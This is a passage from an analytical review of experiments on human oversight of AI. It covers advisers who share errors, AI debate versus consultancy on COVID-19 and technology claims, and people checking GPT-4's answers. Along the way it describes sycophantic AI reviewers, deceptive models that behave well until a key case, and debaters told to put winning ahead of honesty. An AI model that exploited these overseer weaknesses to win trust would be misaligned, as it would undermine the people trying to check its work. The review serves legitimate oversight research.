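Pescetelli and Yeung had earlier used a similar task to test how shared errors affect trust. They gave 46 people four advisers. Each adviser was right either 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time, with one adviser for each combination. Half of the participants got feedback. Those without it rated the advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and their ratings did not reliably distinguish the more accurate advisers. The more accurate advisers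 had somewhat more influence on their decisions, though, so these participants may have noticed differences in accuracy that they didn't express in their ratings.

Participants with feedback rated the advisers mainly on accuracy, but agreement still raised an adviser's ratings and its influence. This is a reason to interpret the 52% in the table cautiously, because feedback may weaken the appeal of agreement without removing it. However, the groups in this experiment were small, and participants did not choose their advisers.

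Another of their experiments, which analysed data from 48 people, compared advisers that were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. When a participant's answer was right, one adviser was more likely to agree if the participant was confident, and another was more likely to agree if the participant was unsure. People rated the first adviser highest when they received no feedback, but lowest when they did. With feedback, they preferred the second adviser, whose advice was more useful because it gave them more new information.

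An AI reviewer could share the manager's errors because it learned from the same manuals or because it is sycophantic. Either way, her trust would grow fastest where she most needed a second opinion. A department that keeps whichever automated grader best matches its staff's marks runs the same risk, because it also relies on agreement.

### Advice that matches the known odds

The advisers in these experiments agreed or disagreed with an answer that the participant had worked out. Advice can also match what anyone would expect from the odds alone. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested whether such advice makes people want more advice from the same adviser. Economists who study experts' reputations have often assumed that it does, which would give experts a reason to tell clients what they already expect.

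In a laboratory in Toulouse, 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect, meaning always right, or defective, meaning right half the time. Its first message was free. For the next draw, in which a correct guess earned 500 points, participants could buy another message from the same adviser for 5 points. They did not learn whether their first guess was right until the round was over, so the colour the adviser had named was their only clue to its quality.

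With seven green balls, a perfect adviser says green 70% of the time and a defective one 50%. After a green message, the probability that the adviser is perfect is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. After a blue message, it is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. At 38%, a second message isn't worth buying, because green would remain the best guess whatever the message was. A participant who reasoned correctly would buy more advice after a green message but not after a blue one.

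The adviser's first message made no difference to how often participants bought a second one or how much they offered for it. Ninety-nine of them also stated how likely they thought it was that the adviser was perfect. With seven green balls, their average answer was only 4.8 points higher after green than after blue, when it should have been about 21 points higher. About half never changed their view of the adviser. Yet most people followed the advice when they guessed, so they were using it without considering what it showed about the adviser.

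Some rounds had two advisers, which brought the task closer to choosing a source. If the advisers contradicted each other, the rules ensured that one was perfect and the other defective. With seven green balls, the adviser that had said green had a 70% chance of being the perfect one. The best plan was therefore to buy only from that adviser, but participants tended to buy from both or from neither.

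In this design, the confirming adviser was the better choice, and participants failed to notice. Their indifference was an error, the opposite of overvaluing agreement, so it is not good news about confirmation-seeking.

The result is also compatible with Jaquiery and Yeung's finding that people prefer advisers who agree with them. Their participants had many exchanges with each adviser and committed to an answer each time, whereas Bregolin and colleagues gave people a single message to compare with a number of balls. The results may differ because Jaquiery and Yeung's participants had opinions of their own. Bregolin and colleagues cite a trial by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice more highly when it matched their own view of the best investment strategy. The manager has an opinion about her software, so her position is probably closer to the investors'.

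### How far feedback corrects trust

The advisers so far have only given answers, but an AI reviewer can also argue for them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Each student first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with the model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In their third experiment, it defended the correct answer throughout the first four conversations with some students and the wrong answer throughout the first four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95% sure of.

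The researchers randomly chose which students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Among students who saw it, the assistant with the perfect record talked 67% out of their correct answer, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference. Four rounds of feedback taught people to resist a bad assistant, but also made them vulnerable to a good one that had started to mislead them. A manager who tests a reviewer only on easy software could develop the same misplaced trust before hard cases come up.

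The students without feedback could not use agreement to judge their assistant either. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each student had answered two correctly and two incorrectly. An assistant that was always right therefore agreed with the student twice, and so did one that was always wrong. This is the case *q* = 0.5 in the formula, where agreement carries no information. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have blocked one way people normally learn about advisers. Their result shows how people fare without feedback or informative agreement. Each student also had only one assistant, so the experiment measured how much people relied on an adviser, not which adviser they would choose.

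Feedback did not show the students why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, which also gave feedback, they recognised that the consistently wrong assistant was usually wrong. But they rated errors and instructions to mislead them as almost equally likely explanations. The difference matters to an overseer because she can learn where a mistaken evaluator tends to go wrong, while a deceptive one may behave well until an important case.

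People can also be slow to use feedback, particularly when they start with a high opinion of AI systems. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants estimated how well another person or an AI system would do on sets of problems, and learned the result after each set. Their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still expected the least accurate partners to do about as well as themselves, although those partners scored about three points lower than the average participant. Feedback had done little to correct participants' views of their own performance.

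The manager's feedback would also be one-sided. She learns whether the software she accepts works, because people use it, but she may never learn whether the software she sent back was sound. If she follows the lenient reviewer through 200 pieces, she accepts 165 and sees 15 of them fail. If she follows the strict reviewer, she accepts 105 and sees none fail, but she doesn't find out that 45 of the pieces it rejected were sound. The lenient reviewer is right more often overall, but from what she sees, it is wrong 9% of the time and the strict reviewer is never wrong.

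## Judging two AI debaters when the judge already has an opinion

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments talked with one assistant at a time, and nobody challenged what it told them. In a debate, an opponent challenges each debater's claims, and the judge's opinion can affect little except her verdict. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested how well people reach that verdict on a subject they already hold strong views about, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

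The researchers recruited judges through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 650 US residents about COVID-19, including where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. They shortlisted 158 of them and ended up with 68 whose answers were clear and who took the tasks seriously. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

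The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness". Experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles. The researchers removed claims that were vague, out of date or easy to judge, and gave each judge up to 15 that related to the survey questions.

In each session, the judge first marked a claim true or false and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, one for the claim and one against it, and the judge could question either copy in every round. In consultancy, a single copy argued for its assigned answer, and the judge could question it in the same way. The AI systems could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, which the judge could not read herself. They were instructed to put winning ahead of honesty and were told nothing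 about the judge's beliefs. At the end, the judge gave a second verdict and confidence rating and explained her decision.

All 68 judges did consultancy first, which produced 448 usable sessions. The researchers then picked 51 of them for another 448 sessions of debate, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful, which may explain some of debate's success.

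### Accuracy before and after

The table shows how often judges were right about the claims.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges assessing claims about COVID-19 were right 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after consultancy. The published abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (NeurIPS 2025) also covers human judges assessing claims about climate change, and reports that debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 points over consultancy across the two subjects. The improvement on climate claims was therefore presumably closer to 4 points.

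The abstract also reports an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, measured as accuracy after debate minus accuracy after consultancy. Debate made both groups about 7 points more accurate than their own first answers, so the sceptics' smaller figure does not show that debate did less for people whose opinions were wrong. The figures differ because consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate.

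The difference in debate's lead over consultancy between judges with different beliefs may be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues tested whether the lead depended on the judge's beliefs, accounting for each judge having completed several sessions, and the result was not statistically significant. The 4.7-point gap for sceptics was not significant either. It is labelled significant in one figure caption, but the p-value in the text is 0.2, which is more plausible for about 220 sessions of each kind.

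The 7-point gain is the better measure of what debate achieved, and it is modest. For comparison, Liu and colleagues shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards one side of a debate by changing how it argued, whether or not that side was right.

### How often judges kept their first answer

One debater always defended the judge's first answer, so judges who kept that answer sided with the debater who shared their view. Mainstream judges kept their first answer in 76% of debates, and sceptics in 72%.

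Keeping an answer is a mistake only if the answer is wrong. The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report are detailed enough to work out how many judges changed their minds in each direction:

| Judges and method | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |
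| Sceptical, debate | 23 of 134 (17%) | 38 of 82 (46%) |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 33 of 131 (25%) | 44 of 90 (49%) |

Across both groups, judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it about as often in debates (45%) as in consultancies (46%). Debate's whole advantage came from judges who began with the right answer, who gave it up in 15% of debates and 31% of consultancies.

Debate mainly protected people from being talked out of correct answers. In consultancy, when the AI system argued against a judge's correct answer, 61% of mainstream judges and 39% of sceptics gave in. This is closer to automation bias than to confirmation bias, since these judges trusted the machine over their own opinion. In a debate, a second system was there to point out flaws in the first one's case.

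Among judges whose first answer was wrong, 75% corrected it when a consultant happened to argue for the truth, but only 19% changed their minds when the consultant argued for their mistake. Debate fell between the two. A consultant guaranteed to argue for the truth whenever the judge was wrong would easily beat debate, but arranging this would require knowing the answer in advance.

When judges began with a wrong answer, the debater defending that answer won 55% of the time. Some of this apparent confirmation bias may be reasonable. A judge who learns nothing useful from a debate should keep her first answer if she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and 63% of all judges' first answers were right. Difficulty also plays a part. When a claim misleads people at first, the truth about it may also be hard to argue, in which case even a judge with no opinion would often end up wrong. Comparing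 judges who began with opposite answers and then read the same debate would separate the effect of opinion from that of difficulty.

### Strong opinions and confidence

The more confident judges were in a wrong first answer, the less often they corrected it after a debate. Judges who had rated their confidence at 40 or below corrected their answer in 61.5% of debates, compared with 50% for those with moderate confidence and 33% for those who had rated it above 70. In this most confident group, judges corrected 42% of wrong answers after consultancy. The difference from debate could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that debate was better at changing firmly held wrong opinions.

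This pattern doesn't establish that the judges were biased either, since a person who is very sure of something ought to need more evidence to change her mind. But these judges were often sure without good reason. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, the judges scored 0.272 before debate, so they would have done better by saying 50% every time. After debate they scored 0.231, a small improvement. Consultancy worsened their score from 0.266 to 0.335 because it left many judges surer of wrong answers.

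Rahman and colleagues also used a score that combines accuracy and confidence. It rises when a judge becomes surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one. Debate raised the score by about 15 points among both sceptics and mainstream judges. Consultancy raised it by 7 points among sceptics, which was not statistically significant, and lowered it by 13 among mainstream judges. Some judges who kept a wrong answer after a debate may therefore have become less sure of it. An overseer who only accepts or rejects the software, without reporting her confidence, would not reveal such a change.

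### How much of this applies to harder questions

Consultancy is a weak baseline for evaluating debate because few people would use an AI system set up to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy, in which the system chooses which answer to argue for, would be a stronger baseline because a capable system would usually choose the right one.

The experiment's setup also favored the honest debater. The researchers gave both debaters web pages to cite. They easily found reliable pages for the true side but often had to search untrustworthy websites for the false side, so the honest debater probably had better evidence. By the time of the study, scientists had spent years establishing the facts about COVID-19, and GPT-4o had been trained on a great deal of text about them. On an unsettled question, neither debater would have such an advantage, and the honest one might be unable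 to confirm that it was right.

A more basic problem is that the judges' opinions about COVID-19 hardly affected their first answers. Before debate, sceptics judged 62.0% of the claims correctly and mainstream judges 64.2%. If distrust of vaccines and masks had misled the sceptics on these claims, they should have scored well below the mainstream judges. Many of the claims don't clearly divide the two camps. For example, one is that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, which a person who thinks all masks are useless could accept as readily as one who wears a surgical mask.

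The study is therefore good evidence that people with unorthodox views on a subject can judge debates about it nearly as well as anyone else. It is weaker evidence that debate overcomes those views, because they were only a small obstacle to the sceptics' judging well.

### When a general belief does mislead

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing this. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules. For each topic they wrote a true general statement and a false one, and then pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For instance, someone who believes no one has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would probably also believe that the United States gave up on supersonic airliners in the 1970s after research found them unviable. The supposedly true alternative was that a government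 ban on supersonic passenger flights held back an existing market.

Participants chose between the general statements, then between two specific ones, and then read a debate about the specific question. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and participants could not question them. Each participant judged only one debate, and different people took part in consultancy, so debate could not benefit from practice or from the selection of good judges, as it might have in the COVID-19 study.

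This time the general belief mattered a great deal. Before the debate, people with the right general belief were right about the specific question 62% of the time, and people with the wrong one only 20% of the time. After the debate, the figures were 70% and 44%. Accuracy across all 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. The increases within the two groups were not significant, but the groups were small (47 and 45 people).

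A mistaken general belief made people much more likely to start with a wrong specific answer, but there is no sign that it made them harder to correct. The reported percentages imply that 13 of the 36 people with the mistaken belief who started with a wrong answer corrected it (36%), compared with 6 of 18 in the other group (33%). The group with the mistaken belief gained far more overall because twice as many of them had a wrong answer to correct.

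The comparison with consultancy also gave results similar to those for COVID-19. Among people who began with a wrong answer, 35% corrected it after a debate and 41% after consultancy. Among those who began with a right answer, 11% gave it up after a debate and 44% after consultancy. In both studies, which used different models, topics and designs, debate's advantage over consultancy was that fewer people gave up right answers. Neither study was designed to test this, and the numbers in the second are small.

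Accuracy after debate was still low, at 57.6%. With only 92 judges, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so the result is not clearly better than chance. Some of the rise from 41.3% could have come from judges guessing again, because guesses are right half the time on average. But guessing can't explain all of it, because judges gave up wrong answers three times as often as right ones, and guessing would have made them give up both equally often.

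To test whether correcting a belief about one question would also improve answers to related questions, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same rate as those who answered the debated question. But this was not significantly better than chance, so it is only weak evidence that the debates changed people's wider beliefs.

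Consultancy again raised people's average confidence, from 57% to 73%, but not their accuracy, which slipped from 51% to 49%. Debate raised confidence less, from 58% to 68%. An overseer who felt more certain after talking to a single AI system would have no reason to think she had become more likely to be right.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. The "false" statement in the supersonic example is partly true, because the US government did pay for work on a supersonic airliner before Congress cut off the money in 1971. A judge who sided with that statement after reading the debate may not have been entirely wrong.

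Neither study tested judges whose opinions were both strong and misleading, the combination that matters most for oversight. The judges in the COVID-19 study had strong opinions, but these rarely misled them about the claims. Carro and colleagues' judges had general beliefs that often misled them, but they had probably given the topics little thought before taking part and had no personal stake in them. The experiments therefore don't show how a manager who has spent months defending an AI system would judge a debate about its latest piece of work when she is wrong about that work.

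### Earlier debates about unfamiliar stories

Most earlier debate experiments with human judges avoided prior opinions by using questions about a short story the judge had not read or had seen only briefly. The judge might guess which answer was correct from the wording, but had no existing beliefs about the characters.

Parrish and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2022 and found that reading the arguments did not make judges more accurate. The debates lasted only one or two turns, and judges had limited time to look through the story themselves.

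*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reported more success. The debates ran longer, and judges could see only the passages of the story that the debaters chose to quote. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models instead of people as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without the story or a debate.

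That is an improvement of 28 points, compared with 7 in the COVID-19 study. Debate may help most when it gives the judge information she lacks, and less when she has to revise something she already believes, as Carro and colleagues suggest to explain a similar contrast between AI judges. But the studies also differed in whether judges could trust the evidence. Software marked the quotations from the stories as genuine, so judges could rely on them whichever side produced them. The judges of COVID-19 claims saw citations from both sides but couldn't check them. That left them little to go on besides how plausible each argument sounded, and an argument usually sounds more plausible to a judge if it fits what she already believes.

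This suggests that the manager would benefit more from a debate about her software if the debaters could show her evidence she can check without trusting either of them, such as a test that fails when she runs it. No published experiment appears to have varied both the judge's prior opinion and her ability to check the evidence, so we don't know how much checkable evidence would make up for a wrong opinion.

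### AI judges with assigned opinions

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Rahman and colleagues also tried AI ones. They gave GPT-4o a persona based on each human judge, including the person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge debates on the same kinds of claims. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

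The personas did not make the AI judges behave more like the people they imitated, so these results do not establish that an AI system with human beliefs is a better judge than a human with the same beliefs. Given the same debates, AI judges with personas reached the human's verdict 66% of the time, and those without personas 68%. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, by the formula for agreement in the previous section. The personas may have improved GPT-4o's judgment for some other reason, perhaps by prompting it to consider the claims from more than one point of view.

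Carro and colleagues got quite different results when they told AI judges to hold a particular general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when the belief was wrong and rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was right. Debate instead raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20% when it began with the wrong belief.

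These judges had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view, but to abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The two instructions could conflict, so a model that keeps a wrong answer may be following the first one rather than weighing the arguments badly. People with real opinions have no such instruction, so an AI judge with an assigned opinion is a poor guide to what they would do as judges.

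## Checking an answer after learning what the model thinks

In the debates about COVID-19 and little-known technologies, researchers told the AI systems which answers to defend. Outside experiments, an overseer usually learns which answer the system itself prefers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that once a system is in use, oversight often means that a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The manager faces this decision whenever an AI system gives her a finished program, because delivering the program implies that it works.

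This is open consultancy, in which a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the consultant. If the model is right 75% of the time, an overseer who checks its answers must be right more than 75% of the time to do better than accepting them all.

### An early success and a simpler explanation

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, reported that people could pass this test just by talking to the model. They used two sets of four-choice questions. MMLU has exam questions at school, university and professional level. QuALITY has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to look through. Participants could question an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters in any way they liked.

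On the exam questions, people answered 57% correctly alone and 75% with the model. The model alone scored between 57% and 66%, depending on how the researchers prompted it. On the stories, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored between 59% and 67% alone.

These averages come from only four people for each set of questions. Bowman and colleagues had hired five for each, but excluded the one who did far better without help than the others, because the experiment was meant for people who knew less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which overseers rarely do, although their accuracy hardly improved over time.

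Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent no messages. Careful questioning would not obviously produce this pattern. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with an average of 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

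The reanalysis suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. By a rough calculation, a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the others, with a one in four chance of being right, would score 57% alone, as the participants did. If she instead accepted the model's answer whenever she didn't know, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, she would score about 76%, close to the 75% the participants scored with the model.

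The match is not proof, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. Hard questions also lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use, so the message counts alone cannot show that people were deferring. But the calculation shows that people could have beaten the model without detecting any of its mistakes. That advantage would disappear if the model already had all their knowledge.

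This explanation doesn't work for the stories, where participants had no knowledge of their own to contribute and the number of messages made no difference. Participants could verify what the model told them about the stories, and some asked it for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. Their improvement on this task is better evidence of real checking.

### Questioning the model, with and without both arguments

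Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on questions that few participants could answer themselves. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

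Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then questioned the model, without using the web, and gave their final probabilities. The instructions taught them techniques that had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking for individual facts first and restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, in a setup that resembled a single-round debate.

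Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time. The gap between 71% and 75% was statistically significant, so people would have done better to accept every answer. Recchia and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, where people working with AI systems did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

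The participants were less accurate than the model because they lost more correct answers than they gained. By the reported figures, the model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people reached the right answer on 72 of these, or 38%. On the 576 questions it got right, they missed the right answer about 18% of the time, losing roughly 100 correct answers. At the same rates, their accuracy with a model that was right 95% of the time would be only about 80%. People might trust such a model more and overrule it less, but then they would probably also catch fewer of its mistakes.

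Even the count of 72 successes overstates how well participants checked. In 20 of these conversations, the model gave the right answer this time and stuck to it. In 12 others, participants succeeded by luck, by entering the opposite of what they meant, or by other means unrelated to questioning the model. In the remaining 40, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not expose a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

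Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. The researchers measured this in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an answer is right and the probability that it is wrong. On average, people who had not read the arguments moved 1.60 towards the model's answer, and those who had read them moved 1.07. Someone who began at 50% would end at 83% after the first shift and 74% after the second.

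Someone who had no idea of the answer and knew only that the model was right three times in four should move by 1.10. By that measure, people who read both arguments moved about the right amount, and the others moved too far. But participants knew only that the model was right most of the time, and their conversations gave them other evidence.

The arguments helped most on questions the model got wrong, where people who had read them were significantly more accurate than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much accuracy improved. The model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so an effect confined to those questions is hard to detect in overall accuracy. A 20-point gain on them would raise overall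 accuracy by 5 points.

The arguments also made people's final probabilities less accurate. People who read them had a Brier score of 0.376, worse than the 0.329 for people who did not, probably on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0.5. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model usually being right, which meant that people usually benefited from trusting it more. With a less reliable model, the ranking might be reversed.

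### Twenty minutes of research

The participants in the first experiment spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and could consult only the model. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers for the second experiment and paid them $17.50 per question. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions again had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban.

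Participants gave a probability before seeing anything, another after reading an answer by the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a third after about 20 minutes of web research. They were not allowed to use other AI systems. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy on these questions was 75%. Both experiments used models that are now long out of date.

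Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one task, they had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 picked the sentence containing *klaku*, on the grounds that the other sentence used *krixa*, which meant "to scream". Its first two research questions were about what each word meant.

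| Help available | Accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and web research | 73% | 6 points |
| Web research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | |

The research questions did not improve accuracy. Among the first 67 participants, those who received them did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%. The remaining 39 worked under revised instructions and could earn $15 for each correct answer on most of the questions. In that group, accuracy was 75% with the research questions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

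Poor guidance is one likely reason. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of GPT-4's research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. On average, the experts approved only 39% of them, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. People who received the research questions moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but no less when it was wrong, so the guidance did not make them better at spotting mistakes.

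The most worrying result is that participants in both groups were, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn a bonus for being right. Participants did have some ability to tell good answers from bad, since over the whole task they moved further towards GPT-4's right answers than towards its wrong ones.

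### Was it confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. Once participants had seen GPT-4's answer, they expected it to be right and may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of it. Participants' explanations fit this account. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

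But some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose the manager consults a model that is right 75% of the time, and her research would expose one in five of its wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds no error, she should raise her confidence from 75% to 79%. Because her research would miss four in five of the wrong answers, she would become more confident in those too, even without any bias.

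But her average confidence in the wrong answers should fall. In one case in five she would find the mistake and her confidence would drop to zero, and in the other four it would rise to 79%, for an average of 63%. The same is true of other kinds of evidence. If a person's initial confidence is justified and she knows how strong her evidence is, further research will on average make her less sure of wrong answers. So justified trust in GPT-4 explains why participants moved towards its answer when they first saw it, but not why research then moved them further towards its mistakes.

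Participants may have been too cautious at first. They knew when they gave their second rating that they were about to investigate, and some may have held back until then. If they initially gave GPT-4's answers less than a 75% chance of being right, part of the later rise could have been a delayed response to GPT-4's general reliability.

Participants may instead have overestimated what their research could reveal. Finding no mistake is strong evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have uncovered one. It is doubtful that a non-expert would find a mistake about surgery or contract law in 20 minutes. A participant could overestimate her search without favouring the model, since she might draw the same conclusion from an equally fruitless search about an answer she had no reason to believe.

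Misleading search results could have had the same effect. GPT-4 was trained on much the same material that people find on the web, so a page that oversimplifies a legal rule might mislead both. The ten people who used only the web scored 73% on questions that people could barely answer without help, which is some evidence against this as a general explanation. But their overall score doesn't show how they did on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. There were only three of these in each subject, so misleading sources on a few of them could have produced much of the rise.

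A wrong answer can also contain a lot of true information. GPT-4 might describe a rule of evidence and its exceptions correctly, then apply the wrong exception. A participant who looked up the rule would find that GPT-4 had described it accurately and might trust its conclusion more. Recchia and colleagues would count this as confirmation bias, because she tested the answer in a way likely to support it. To find the mistake, she would have needed to look for the best case for the other answer.

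The instructions may have encouraged this kind of checking. Recchia and colleagues told the first group to use any time left after reaching a conclusion to verify claims in the AI's answer. They dropped this instruction for the second group, whose confidence in wrong answers still rose, so the instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

The experiment therefore gives good reason to think people learned less from their research than they believed. Confirmation bias is a plausible cause, but the design can't separate it from other possible causes. Researchers could test this more clearly by telling some participants that GPT-4 had chosen one answer and others that it had chosen the opposite. If each group became more confident in the answer it was shown, misleading web pages could not be the cause, because pages that favoured one answer would have lowered confidence in the other.

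### The ten people without AI help

The people who worked without GPT-4's answer did about as well as everyone else, but this is weak evidence that the answer was useless. There were only ten of them, and their scores varied so much that the true average for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The researchers also recruited them separately instead of assigning them at random.

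Two of the ten people who did not see GPT-4's answers scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who did. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of the 106. Seeing the answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones by drawing everyone's score towards the model's score of 75%. If the ten were otherwise like the rest, and GPT-4's answers made no difference, the chance of both top scores falling in this group would be less than 1%. However, a pattern noticed only after seeing the results is weaker evidence than this figure suggests.

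GPT-4's answers and web research were each about 75% accurate alone, and people who had both did no better, though in principle they could have. Suppose that research settles 46% of the questions and a person guesses on the rest, which would give her the 73% that the unaided group scored. If she could tell which questions she had settled, and accepted GPT-4's answer on the others, she would score about 86%. The gain would be smaller in practice, since questions that are hard to research may also be hard for the model. The lack of any gain suggests that people either researched differently after seeing an answer or could not tell when their own findings deserved more trust than the model's.

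### What AI judges do when the model is wrong

Recchia and colleagues say their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tested. A proper debate might do better, but they knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with a leading model, and the closest comparison uses AI judges.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared open consultancy with a method called open debate. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer that the model gives when asked directly, and the other argues against it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. They answered nine sets of questions, whose subjects included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science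 and images.

The judges found a lone consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate they were much better at rejecting the model's wrong answers, but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. Recchia and colleagues found something similar when they showed people both arguments, except that their participants did not appear to lose accuracy when the model was right.

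Whether debate improves accuracy overall depends on how often the model is wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer to 84% of the questions that involved neither images nor an article hidden from the judge, or more than five right answers for every wrong one. To raise overall accuracy, debate therefore had to improve judges' accuracy on wrong answers by more than five percentage points for each point it lowered their accuracy on right answers. Kenton and colleagues found that on these questions the strongest judge was about equally accurate with debate and open consultancy, while the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Open consultancy also gave higher accuracy on reading comprehension, where the model was right 88% of the time.

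If a missed flaw is much worse for an overseer than a false alarm, she might still prefer debate even if it made her slightly less accurate. The same applies to the two arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who accepts whatever the model prefers will reward its mistakes as well as its correct answers, and that training on those rewards could reinforce both.

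This evidence has limits. For the open methods, Kenton and colleagues reused existing debates and consultations with assigned answers, picking out the side that matched the model's own choice, rather than running separate experiments. Questions that the model gets wrong are also likely to be harder than average, which lowers the judges' accuracy on them under either method. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

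### When the overseer can guess the model's answer

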